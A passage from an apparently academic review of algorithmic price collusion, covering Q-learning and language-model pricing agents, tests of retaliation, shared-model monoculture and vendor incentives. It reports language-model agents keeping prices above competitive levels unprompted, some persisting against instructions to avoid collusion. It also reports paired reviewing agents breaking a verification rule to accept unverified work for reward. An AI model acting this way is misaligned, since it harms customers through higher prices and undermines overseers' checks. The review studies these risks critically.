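The competitive result also depends on both sellers using such a program. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2024) shows that if one seller uses a program with no swap regret, the other can keep prices high by drawing its prices from a fixed distribution. In the market with identical goods, the second seller can charge a price of 1 in 37% of rounds and spread its remaining prices between 0.37 and 1 so that the learner does best just below 1. The learner settles there and makes the sale whenever the second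 seller charges 1, while the second seller makes the sale in the other rounds. Each earns about 0.37 per round on average, and customers pay an average price of about 0.74.

The second seller never responds to its rival, so it cannot be threatening the rival with retaliation. Neither seller could earn more by switching programs, so neither has failed to optimise. This is the strongest counterexample to the view that retaliation and poor learning are the only explanations.

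The second seller does have swap regret, because it sometimes charges 0.50 while its rival charges almost 1. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) points out that a regulator could therefore detect it by auditing both sellers for a closely related kind of regret. However, the seller could not collect the missed profit. Regret is calculated with the rival's past prices held fixed, but if the seller regularly charged 0.98, the learner would begin to undercut it.

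*Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that Q-learning sellers can also sustain a collusive price through "naive collusion", in which neither punishes the other. A test for retaliation alone would miss it. The paper's condition for high prices is easier to meet when programs explore less or give more weight to recent experience.

### Traders who hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found two mechanisms that led to collusive profits in the same simulated market. In every round, two Q-learning speculators trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. They know what it will be worth at the end of the round, but not how much noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, will order. Other investors ignore news about the asset and buy more when it is cheap. A market maker observes the total orders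 and sets a price, trying to limit both its inventory and its pricing errors.

Each speculator chooses an order based on the asset's current value and on the previous round's value and price. The speculators are buyers competing on quantity. Buying a lot pushes the price up for both, so they earn more together if they hold back.

With the main settings in Dou and colleagues, the price is very close to 1 (the asset's average value) plus total orders divided by 500. Suppose the speculators learn that the asset will be worth 2. The table shows what happens when noise traders place no orders.

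| | Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 each | 1.67 | 56 each |
| Both hold back as a cartel | 125 each | 1.50 | 62.5 each |
| One cheats on the cartel | 187.5 and 125 | 1.625 | 70 and 47 |

Cheating raises the price by 0.125. In the low-noise version of the market, noise traders typically move the price by only 0.0002, so the cheating is immediately visible in the price. In the high-noise version, they typically move it by 0.2, which is enough to hide the cheating.

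When prices are informative, the agents learn something close to Green and Porter's price wars. They trade cautiously after moderate price movements and aggressively after large ones. Early in training, the agents estimate the highest value for large orders because the other agent is choosing at random. Once both trade aggressively, those estimates fall. Through occasional exploration, the agents then learn that cautious trading earns more after a moderate price movement. When both trade cautiously, price movements stay moderate, so they keep trading cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

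When prices are not informative, the agents still hold back, but the cause is a bias in how they learn. Noise affects the profit on large orders most. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time as a speculator, the speculator loses money and sharply lowers its estimate of what large orders are worth. It then avoids large orders, so it doesn't correct the estimate. If noise traders sell instead, the speculator overestimates the value of large orders, but it then places more of them and corrects the estimate. Only the underestimates last, so both agents end up too cautious, and both profit from it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

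The retaliation mechanism works only when there is little noise and many investors ignore news. When few investors ignore news, the market maker puts more weight on inferring the asset's value from orders. The speculators must trade cautiously to protect their information, so they can learn little from the price about whether anyone has cheated. In that case, the learning bias dominates even if noise is low.

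Dou and colleagues found that more noise weakens collusion based on retaliation but strengthens collusion based on the bias. More patience strengthens retaliation-based collusion and has little effect on the bias-based kind. Having fewer speculators strengthens both.

Collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate under both mechanisms. In the example above, where the asset is worth 2, the pricing error rises from 0.33 under competition to 0.50 under a cartel. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by the ratio of the variance of the speculators' orders to that of the noise traders' orders. A full cartel would reduce this ratio by 44%, because the speculators' orders shrink by a quarter.

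Both mechanisms meet Dou and colleagues' definition of collusion, which requires extra profits and an opportunity to gain in the short run at others' expense. They acknowledge that the learning bias may not count under Calvano and colleagues' narrower definition. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling either mechanism collusion, since the agents made no agreement and had no intent, but the losses to other traders are the same whatever the behaviour is called.

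The simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. Trading firms could run that many in a simulator, but it is less clear whether the resulting strategies would work against other programs in a real market.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Retaliation and failed learning lead to different predictions if researchers interfere with the agents.

| Test | If agents deter undercutting | If agents have not learned that it pays |
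|---|---|---|
| Force one agent to cut its price | The cut loses money | The cut usually makes money |
| Train a new rival against an agent that no longer learns | The rival keeps the high price | The rival earns more by deviating |
| Remove patience or memory | Prices fall | Prices can stay high |
| Increase exploration | Prices stay high | Prices fall |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the forced price cut with 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents and found that the cut lost money in 92% of pairs. They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. As Epivent and Lambin had found earlier, the rival responded by cutting its own price. This happened in 960 pairs, with the rival's price falling on average from 1.78 to about 1.51. Prices then recovered as they did after an undercut.

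In 914 of the pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same price or cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Even agents with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though they took an average of 14 rounds instead of 5. Recovery alone is therefore weak evidence of a punishment scheme. The result with random tables also weakens the argument from small price cuts, because arbitrary responses can send prices down before they return.

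Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede that a punishment scheme may respond to price increases as well as cuts, but their second test gives stronger evidence against punishment. They stopped one agent from learning and calculated the most profitable strategy against it. This strategy earned 17.5% more on average than the agent's original partner had earned. A single undercut from a price of 1.78 adds only about half a percent to discounted profit, so most of the gain must come from deviating over many rounds. In every pair but one, at least one agent could gain by deviating.

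Calvano and colleagues had reported that in half of their sessions both agents played a best response along the path they followed, and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. They concluded that even a smart opponent would have "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% figure measures a change in one round followed by a return to the learned strategy, whereas their own calculation lets the agent change its whole plan. The available gain also depended on training, falling to 10.4% when they trained five pairs until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment. Five pairs are too few to show how far the gain would fall with more exploration.

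The calculation requires access to the agent's full table. A competitor or regulator could instead train a new program against a fixed copy of the agent. Q-learning is much more reliable against an opponent that doesn't change. If the new program learned to undercut and earned more, it would have found a profitable deviation without anyone having to guess its form.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents that had trained separately and switched learning off. The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. If both sellers charged those prices steadily, the collusion index would fall from about 0.86 to 0.22. Calvano and colleagues had seen almost the same drop in the collusion index, from 0.85 to about 0.20, at the start of a similar test. Their agents kept learning, and profits recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. The agents had adapted to a particular partner, but new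 partners could coordinate again fairly quickly.

Changing the learning settings produces evidence for both sides. Prices fall when agents lack patience or memory, and profits tend to rise with exploration. Both findings favour retaliation. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found that agents almost always punished deviations under some schedules for updating prices, but showed no clear punishment and colluded less under another.

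The number of available prices also matters. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number from 15 to 200 without lengthening the training, so the agents tested each possibility less often. The price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, whereas it should have risen if a lack of testing were enough to keep prices high.

These results suggest that Q-learning agents deter simple undercutting but fail to find more profitable deviations. Programs that learn better might find those deviations, or they might learn to deter them. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that more advanced programs reached collusive prices much faster than Q-learning in some runs, with each program playing a best response to the other. But Bichler and colleagues found that PPO, a more advanced method that learns from whole sequences of rounds, moved towards competitive prices whether goods were identical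 or differentiated. Better learning can therefore lead to collusive or competitive prices, so a program has to be tested against the rivals it is likely to face.

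## Do language-model agents raise prices without being told to?

A Q-learning agent needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach a high price, and competitors may be able to exploit it once it gets there. Fish and colleagues count both problems among the main reasons firms might not use such programs. Language models are more practical because they need no training in the market and cope with many environments. If they tend to keep prices high, the effect should appear within a few hundred rounds. Most experiments have tested this in silent markets, where sellers see each other's prices but cannot exchange messages.

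### Two wordings of one instruction

Fish and colleagues used the two-seller logit market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.93. They gave the agents one of two instruction texts, which differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. The agents did not know whether their rival was a person or a program.

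Prices settled above the competitive level with both texts. They were higher with the text that repeated the profit goal, and profits came close to a monopolist's. The pattern held when Fish and colleagues added noise, made demand unequal, paired different algorithms or told the agents to discount the future. It also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model, and in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

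The agents could have gained by undercutting, at least for one round, but they didn't. Agents given the text that led to higher prices also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this concern affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset a session to an earlier round and replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage from another session that recommended avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Passages about undercutting led it to set lower prices.

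The agents also responded to a rival's low price by lowering their own for several rounds, less strongly each time. This does not by itself show punishment, because a seller with no interest in punishing anyone would also cut its price somewhat when a rival does. The response was stronger under the text that led to higher prices, which is better evidence of punishment because the market, and therefore the best reply, was the same under both texts.

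Human managers reason similarly. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Less skilled managers preferred undercutting, overestimated what it would earn, and made less profit. A language model may have learned the same reasoning from its training data, but Fish and colleagues say nobody yet knows what in the training causes this behaviour.

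### Dividing the products

In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, two firms could sell two goods, and each left one of them to its rival. *Institutional AI*, which chose this experiment to replicate, describes the firms as remembering earlier rounds.

To undercut its rival here, a firm would have had to re-enter the rival's market. The profits and costs given earlier imply that dividing the goods between the firms raises the price of each good from 63 to 70 and cuts the quantity from 73 to 60. Customers lose 444 on each good and the firms together gain 356.

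The net loss is small because the division also saves costs. When both firms make both goods, more than a third of each good comes from the firm that makes it less efficiently. An investigator who saw only which firm made which good might conclude that the firms had specialised sensibly, and would need the prices and quantities to see the harm.

### Agents instructed not to collude

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that tacit collusion persists even when the instructions forbid it. Its main experiments used a small, 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in the same two-seller market. Each result is an average over 20 runs of 300 rounds. Every run began with prices within 0.05 of the competitive level, so any larger increase came from the agents' own pricing decisions.

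| Instruction | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit, with explicit encouragement to collude | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| Minimise the price | 1.32 | −0.64 |
| Maximise demand | 1.84 | 0.03 |
| Maximise profit, described only in mathematical symbols | 2.83 | −1.31 |

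The first row is good evidence that a model can raise prices without being told to. The agents' prices started at about 1.47 and averaged 1.67. If both sellers charge 1.67, undercutting adds at most about 4% to a seller's profit for one round, so a small threat would be enough to deter it.

The evidence that collusion persists against instructions is weaker. Agents told to avoid collusion charged more but earned less. Their prices averaged 1.90. If both had charged that in every round, the index would have been almost 1, but it was 0.19 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.47), so some prices must have been much too high or far apart. Customers were worse off, but the sellers did not collude successfully.

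The model was also bad at following other instructions. It charged 1.84 when told to maximise demand, more than when told to maximise profit. Its failure to follow the instruction to "avoid collusion" may therefore have little to do with collusion. According to the paper, the extra text made the model less rational, and GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions.

The model priced much worse when the problem was stated without business vocabulary. It also optimised less well from a symbolic description when it was the only seller, with no rival to coordinate with. It seems to price largely from what it already knows about prices and profits. In a market where that knowledge is misleading, it could set harmful prices without any strategy.

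Telling the agents that someone would monitor their behaviour lowered the index to 0.28, while telling them that someone would monitor their thoughts left it at 0.44. The intervals around these figures overlap, so neither result is conclusive.

According to the paper, collusion should be easier in real markets because they offer richer information, predictable seasons and stable competitors. This is only partly convincing, because real markets are often less stable than the experiments, where each agent faces a single rival that never leaves and, in the main runs, demand that never changes.

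### Instructions written by another model

Companies increasingly use language models to improve their agents' instructions. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tests how this affects prices. Two GPT-5.2 agents competed in four simulated markets for 30 rounds each. An optimising model then read the records and revised a text of general advice, which both agents used in the next set of markets. After three revisions, Tian tested the final advice in four new markets with different demand.

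The agents already charged more than the competitive price before the optimisation. Afterwards, their total profit did not change significantly, but their prices became steadier and each agent's profit moved closer to what it would earn at monopoly prices. The difference between the original agents and those with the final text was significant (p = 0.03), but it is based on only four markets. The behaviour carried over to the new markets.

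The revised text advised agents to keep a stable discount to their rivals' prices, follow those prices when they drift upwards, avoid matching them exactly, and stop testing higher prices after a couple of poor results. Most of this is ordinary advice for a shop, but Tian argues that it helps sellers coordinate when both follow it, since stable discounts let their prices rise together.

The design limits what we can learn from the experiment about independent firms. Both sellers used the same text, and the optimiser had access to each seller's private sales and profits. Tian also describes the optimiser's goal as maximising aggregate profit. If that means the combined profit of both sellers, the optimiser had the same goal as a cartel, although Tian barred it from using the text to pass secret information. Two firms might get a different result if each optimised its own instructions from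 its own records.

### What the agents can see

Bichler and colleagues tested language models in a harsher market than the logit one, with identical goods that cost 0.10 each to make. The cheaper seller serves all 1,000 customers, sellers with equal prices split them, and no customer will pay more than 0.36. Two sellers charging 0.36 earn 130 each per round. If one lowers its price by one step on the grid of 21 prices, it earns 247 and the other earns nothing. When both sellers charge the same price from 0.10 to 0.126, that price counts as competitive, because neither can increase its profit by undercutting it.

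Standard learning programs mostly end up at competitive prices here. Of the 21 pairings that did not include UCB, 20 reached competitive prices, as did five of the seven that included it.

Whether language models raise prices without being told to depends on how the seller sets them up. Bichler and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, in two main configurations. A raw-history agent, like the agents of Fish and colleagues, reads the full record of recent prices and chooses one price every round. A summary agent reads a table showing the average sales and profit at each price it has recently tried, but does not see the rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigns a probability to each of the 21 possible prices, and a program draws its prices from these probabilities until the next decision.

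Two raw-history agents kept prices high in five runs of 300 rounds. Customers kept 15% of the gains from trade, which corresponds to an average price of about 0.32. With two summary agents, in ten runs of 2,000 rounds for each decision interval, customers kept 95%, and the average price was about 0.11. The instructions do not explain the difference, because the summary agents that decided every 50 rounds had the same kind of profit-oriented instruction as the raw-history agents and still competed.

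Bichler and colleagues then returned to the logit market and changed the raw-history agent one feature at a time, with five runs for each version. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agent had to choose from 21 prices and when it had to give probabilities. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the history with a summary each roughly halved the price index. Doing both lowered it further, and the full summary configuration reduced it to 0.13. Single runs varied widely, so only the direction of these effects is reasonably certain.

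These results fit the theories of Stigler and of Green and Porter, in which sellers can keep prices high only if they can notice a price cut. But they also fit a simpler explanation. A summary by price removes the order of events, so an agent cannot tell that its rival's cut followed its own. It can only look for the price that currently sells best.

Some evidence favours the simpler explanation. Bichler and colleagues wrote a short rule that has no representation of a rival. It mostly keeps its previous probabilities for each price, gives more weight to prices that have recently earned money, and rarely tries higher ones. In simulations against the same opponents, the rule ended up within 0.02 of the summary agent's final price on average.

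Firms may adopt language models even if the models compete hard. In ten runs against each of four standard learning programs, the summary agent earned 71–72% of all profits over 2,000 rounds. It undercut the programs while they were still experimenting with high prices. A firm that switched to such an agent would gain at its rival's expense, and customers would still pay fairly low prices. Prices might rise later if the rival also switched and both firms' agents used raw histories.

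### Anchor and harvest

When Bichler and colleagues put differently configured agents into one market, one seller often held a high price while another profited by charging slightly less and taking the customers. They call this pattern "anchor and harvest".

In one run, a raw-history agent faced an agent that read summaries and set probabilities in every round, and both could see the other's prices. After about 45 rounds, both were near the top of the price range. In the last 100 rounds, the raw-history agent always charged 0.36, while its rival charged 0.36 in two thirds of the rounds and one step less in the rest. These prices work out to average earnings of 87 a round for the raw-history agent and 169 for its rival.

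The harvester would have earned 130 by always matching the anchor, so it earned more by undercutting, and the anchor didn't punish it. The anchor gave up a lot of profit. It could have earned about 206 a round by charging one step less if the harvester's prices had stayed the same. It may have judged that this would start a price war, or it may just have stuck with a price that seemed to work. This market would be hard to classify under a definition of collusion that requires rewards and punishments, although customers paid almost the monopoly price.

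Hiding the anchor's prices from the harvester did not restore competition. The harvester's own sales showed that high prices were still profitable, and it raised its prices to follow the anchor's. The anchor sometimes undercut the harvester to win back customers, then returned to a high price. The average price was 0.26, and the harvester took 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. Hiding prices can make agents compete when neither sees the other's prices, but it can fail when one seller keeps its price high anyway.

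The raw-history agent also cooperated with a pricing rule that could not understand an agreement. The rule raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without sales. From the third round, the agent matched the rule's price. Since a tie counted as a sale, the rule kept raising its price and the agent kept following until both reached 0.36 in round 21, where they stayed.

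The agent's high prices did not last against a different opponent, a learning program called coin betting. After each round, coin betting calculates what every price would have earned. It stayed one or two steps below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the agent stopped setting high prices, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Sceptics about collusion would expect a program that learns quickly to undercut high prices in this way.

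The sellers' configuration mattered more than their number. Prices ended close to the competitive level in markets of three that mixed raw-history agents with agents that set probabilities. Three raw-history agents averaged 0.26 in the last 100 rounds. Four of them all charged 0.36 from round 74 onwards, though each earned 65 and could have earned 247 by lowering its price one step. By contrast, groups of four never colluded in the human experiments of Huck, Normann and Oechssler. But each of these results for three and four agents comes from a single run, as do the anchor-and-harvest results, so they show that these outcomes are possible but not how often they occur.

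### Could undercutting have paid?

High prices are evidence of coordination only if a seller could have gained by breaking ranks. In the silent markets above, it could.

| Market | Profit from going along | Profit from the best undercut |
|---|---|---|
| Two logit sellers at 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Two firms that divide the goods | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Two sellers of identical goods at 0.36 | 130 | 247 |
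| Four sellers of identical goods at 0.36 | 65 | 247 |
| Double auction, one lot for each trader | The margin on one lot | A smaller margin on one lot |

The last row comes from *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), which adapted a double auction by Agrawal and colleagues. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers and trade when these meet. The language model GPT-6-Luna ran all five buyers and all five sellers. The sellers could talk in a shared chat, and a simulated chief executive pressed them to raise their margins. Cahyono ran five sessions of 20 trading hours.

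All five sellers asked the same price in every hour, as a cartel might, but in four of the sessions they traded at 86.68 to 90.50 dollars, close to or below the competitive price of 90. Only one session reached a clearly higher price, 97.13 dollars.

Each trader could trade only one lot an hour, so as long as all five buyers were willing to pay the going price, every seller made its sale, and charging less would only have reduced a seller's margin. Cahyono concludes that nothing in this market pulls prices back to the competitive level. When the sessions ran for another ten hours, the price stayed the same even after Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories and chat and removed the pressure from above. The sellers read the public record of trades and copied the last price. Such an experiment cannot show that talking helps sellers resist undercutting each other, because they have nothing to gain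 from it.

### Replacing a seller

If two agents have coordinated, replacing one of them should disrupt the arrangement. Cahyono tried this in a small pilot that used Fish and colleagues' two-seller market and instructions, again with GPT-6-Luna. The pilot counted a market as collusive after two rounds in which both sellers charged between about 1.70 and 2.31. Three of five markets met this condition within 30 rounds. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly price.

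Each of the three collusive markets then continued for ten more rounds in three versions, with none, one or both of the original sellers replaced. Both prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 rounds with the original sellers, in 9 with one new seller, and in 1 with two new sellers. Replacing a seller raised prices rather than introducing competition, because the new sellers opened near the highest price mentioned in their instructions, which was above the monopoly price.

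This model therefore started at a high price, and some pairs learned to lower it to a more profitable level. Compared with the competitive price, the result looks like collusion whether agents raised their prices or lowered them to get there, so the starting price matters. The small DeepSeek model started at the competitive price and moved up, which is much better evidence that agents raise prices than a run in which they start high and come down slowly.

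Cahyono's main experiment had a clearer starting point but did not involve a market. Two agents checked each other's work and could exchange short messages. A rule allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after reading the complete record of it, which was always too long to fit into the messages. The agents earned a reward for judging the work correctly, so breaking the rule and accepting was usually to their advantage. In pairs that never received a reward, the two agents never both accepted. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 pairs once both agents had accepted twice, and then changed one condition at a time.

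After being told that the rewards had ended, both agents still accepted unverified work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Cahyono replaced one agent and stopped the reward, the remaining agent usually continued to accept unverified work, but the newcomer never did. If the reward continued, most pairs with a newcomer from the same model were both accepting unverified work again within five episodes. Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended this behaviour in every case.

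An agent's record of past rounds can evidently keep a habit going after the original reason for it has gone. Pricing agents also keep notes and histories, so a firm that changed its agent's instructions but kept the agent's notes might see less change than it expected. The comparison with a cartel is loose, though, because neither agent had anything to gain by betraying the other. An agent that rejected its partner's sound work would have lost part of its own reward. The agents' loyalty to each other was also limited. In a separate pilot with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the full record. Colluding agents gave 60 answers and never lied, even though the partner lost 10 points when they told the truth.

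### What an agent's reasons can show

Unlike earlier pricing programs, language models write down reasons for their prices. Bichler and colleagues counted themes in these texts. Remarks about the opponent, such as avoiding price wars or setting a high price for the other to follow, appeared in 94% of the raw-history agents' texts and 34% of the summary agents' texts. Remarks about which prices had worked or failed appeared in 21% of the raw-history agents' texts and 98% of the summary agents' texts.

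Some raw-history agents wrote that undercutting the rival would earn more now but might lead it to lower its prices later. The theory of tacit collusion attributes this reasoning to patient sellers. But what the agents wrote about depended heavily on what they could see. In the tests that changed one feature at a time, 96–99% of texts discussed the rival when the agent had a raw history that included the rival's prices, compared with 3–6% when it had a summary without them. An agent with no information about its rival has little to say about it, so the themes alone are not enough to establish what determined the price.

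Fish and colleagues went further by replacing the agent's reasoning, an intervention which showed that placing text about price wars before the agent's decision raises the price it sets. The experiment does not establish that the agent's own text lists everything that influenced its decision, or that its rival would have retaliated. Two agents that each expect a price war can keep prices high even if neither would start one.

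A reasoning model's written reasoning can fail to reflect whether it is pricing competitively or collusively, so innocent-looking text does not rule out collusion. The firm's intent is equally hard to infer, because an instruction to maximise long-run profit was enough to produce high prices.

Behaviour is easier to test because researchers can restart a session from any round, change one seller's price and let the market continue. To find out whether an agent deters undercutting, they would have to search for a pricing strategy that earns more against it while it keeps responding as usual. Bichler and colleagues have not yet done this, so they do not claim that the high prices in their markets are an equilibrium.

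## Does it matter whether sellers use the same model?

In most of the experiments described so far, every seller ran the same program. Some researchers think this sharing is the main danger. If they are right, markets where each seller used a different model would be safer.

Cao and Hu (2026) make this case for language models in *LLM Collusion*. They cite OpenAI's claim that 92% of Fortune 500 companies use its products. A shared model could raise prices in two ways. It may give rivals similar advice because its answers all reflect the same tendencies, and it may learn from all their results if the vendor retrains it on customers' data. Cao and Hu doubt that using different vendors would remove the similarity, because AI companies train on much the same public texts, tune their models to similar human preferences, and sometimes train small models to imitate larger ones.

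### Learning from pooled results

Cao and Hu's theory has two sellers, each of which charges either a high or a low price. Both ask the same language model which to charge, and both follow its advice. A seller's profit depends on a number r between 1 and 2:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges the high price | 2r | r |
| Seller charges the low price | 2 + r | 2 |

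If r is 1.5, each seller earns 3 when both charge the high price and 2 when both charge the low one. But a seller earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

Two numbers describe the language model. Its propensity θ is its internal preference for the high price, which we can read as the chance that it favours that price in a given round. Its output fidelity ρ is the chance that a recommendation matches this preference. At a fidelity of 1, both sellers always get the same advice, and at 0.5 each recommendation is a coin toss. Firms usually want consistent prices, so they turn down the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are), which raises fidelity.

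After a batch of rounds, the vendor retrains the model on both sellers' results. If high recommendations earned more than low ones, θ goes up, and otherwise it goes down.

Retraining can raise θ even though the low price earns more against any given rival price, because a high recommendation to one seller is a sign that the other received one too. Suppose r is 1.5, θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9. When a seller gets a high recommendation, there is an 82% chance that its rival got one too, and the seller earns 2.73 on average. When it gets a low recommendation, that chance is 18%, and the seller earns 2.27 on average. Retraining therefore makes the model favour high prices even more.

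If the errors in the two recommendations are independent, θ rises whenever

correlation between the recommendations > (2 − r) ÷ r

which is one third for r = 1.5. The correlation can be at most (2ρ − 1)², so high prices can take hold only if the fidelity is above 0.79. Above this threshold, the outcome depends on where θ starts.

| Output fidelity | θ must start above | θ then settles at | High recommendations |
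|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | High prices never take hold | – | – |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Unless fidelity is perfect, θ does not reach 1. Once the model nearly always recommends the high price, most low recommendations are errors that reach only one seller. That seller undercuts its rival and earns more, which trains the model to recommend low prices a little more often. Cao and Hu point out that these occasional low prices would make the collusion harder to detect.

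Small batches of data make retraining noisy, and chance can push θ below the level required for collusion. Vendors usually release new versions only every 6 to 12 months, so the batches are large, and a model that starts in the collusive region will almost certainly stay there. Large batches also make competition more certain for a model that starts below that region.

The whole process depends on a mistake in retraining, which credits the high price with profit that came from the rival's high price. If the vendor compared high and low prices against the same rival price, the low price would always earn 2 − r more and θ would fall. Asker and colleagues' programs, which calculate what every other price would have earned, compete for a similar reason.

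Cao and Hu's other assumptions vary in plausibility. Sellers do seem to follow advice. Hovenkamp writes in *algorithmic price fixing* that hotels using one vendor's pricing program could ignore its recommendations but adopted them most of the time. It is less clear that AI companies retrain general-purpose models on pricing results. Cao and Hu's examples of data sharing are a default setting in Google's Gemini, Anthropic's consumer terms and a voluntary xAI scheme that pays developers in credits, but none of these shows that a vendor measures how profitable its price recommendations were. Real sellers also ask about different products with different costs, which makes the recommendations they receive less correlated.

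The revised paper is titled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, without the word "collusion". The new title fits the narrow definition better, because in the theory neither seller responds to the other, and either could earn more by ignoring a high recommendation.

### A vendor that sells to rivals

The vendor of a specialised pricing program could deliberately build in high prices. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) examines whether it would want to. A firm will pay at most the difference between its profit with the program and its profit without it. High prices also benefit firms that don't buy the program, so building them in doesn't necessarily help the vendor sell it. Suppose three of the four logit sellers use a program that charges 2.05. The fourth would earn 0.20 by joining them but up to 0.355 by staying out and undercutting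 them, so it wouldn't take the program even for free.

Harrington found that a vendor designing its program for profit would make prices respond more strongly to changes in demand than the firms' own programs would, which raises the industry's profit and hurts consumers. The vendor would not, however, make the program weaken competition. The analysis assumes that each firm decides separately whether to buy. If the four sellers agreed to adopt the program together and follow it, none could profit by staying out.

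### Changing one thing about a rival

Keppo and colleagues tested whether prices stay high when the sellers differ. Their main agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and competed in the logit market. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
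|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| A 32-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| A patient and a short-sighted agent | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |

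Keppo and colleagues attribute the effect of unequal data to the difficulty of detecting price cuts. Their theory predicts that missing data make collusion harder, but it doesn't predict so large an effect here. With the discount factor of 0.95 specified in the agents' instructions, two sellers could hold the monopoly price even if a rival noticed only 4% of price cuts. In one run they describe in detail, the agent without data kept its price at 1.60 and did not respond when the other tried 1.65. The other agent then settled at 1.55. The two apparently failed to agree on a higher price, rather than failing to enforce one.

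The Q-learning results are harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues trained the Q-learning agents against each other before pairing them with a language model. Calvano and colleagues' agents needed up to tens of thousands of rounds to adapt to a new partner, so a 1,000-round test is too short to show whether the pair would eventually have coordinated. Prices in these runs never settled, so the figures in the table are averages of the lower of the two final prices, which makes them look slightly more competitive than the rest.

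Pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly changed the price, although the agents took 458 rounds on average to converge instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues call the large model the leader and the small one its follower, but in the run they describe, the large model undercut the small one. It charged 1.82 on average over the first 344 rounds, against the small model's 1.89, and later settled at about 1.75 while the small model settled at about 1.80. At those prices the large model earns 0.34 a round and the small one 0.30.

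### Why three sellers charged more than two

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five identical patient agents. They report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but they measure all of these against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the last three columns below use the correct benchmarks. (The collusion index assumes that every seller charges the average price.)

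| Sellers | Average price | Reported increase | Increase over the competitive price for that number | Joint-monopoly price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 1.93 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 2.05 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 2.10 | 0.36 |

Three sellers therefore did even better than the reported figures suggest. The joint-monopoly price is higher with three sellers than with two, but this explains less than half of the difference between 1.80 and 2.00. The rest may be luck, because with three sellers the joint-monopoly price is exactly 2.00, a round number that agents are likely to try and find easy to agree on. The agents did not know the demand formula, and one of them wrote that 2.00 was optimal because it matched the others' prices. Researchers could test whether the round number mattered by changing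 the costs so that the joint-monopoly price was, say, 2.07.

The decline from three sellers to five fits the usual theory. Four sellers took 542 rounds to converge, and five did not converge within 1,000. But even the five-seller market was less competitive than the reported 3% implies.

### Four models in eleven markets

Lee tested the choice of vendor directly, using the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model. Each ran with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. Lee put them into the four-seller market in 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each, and measured the results over the last 50 rounds. A run counted as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those 50 rounds.

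| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Settled runs | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 | 0.24 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 | 0.50 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 | 0.86 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.29 |
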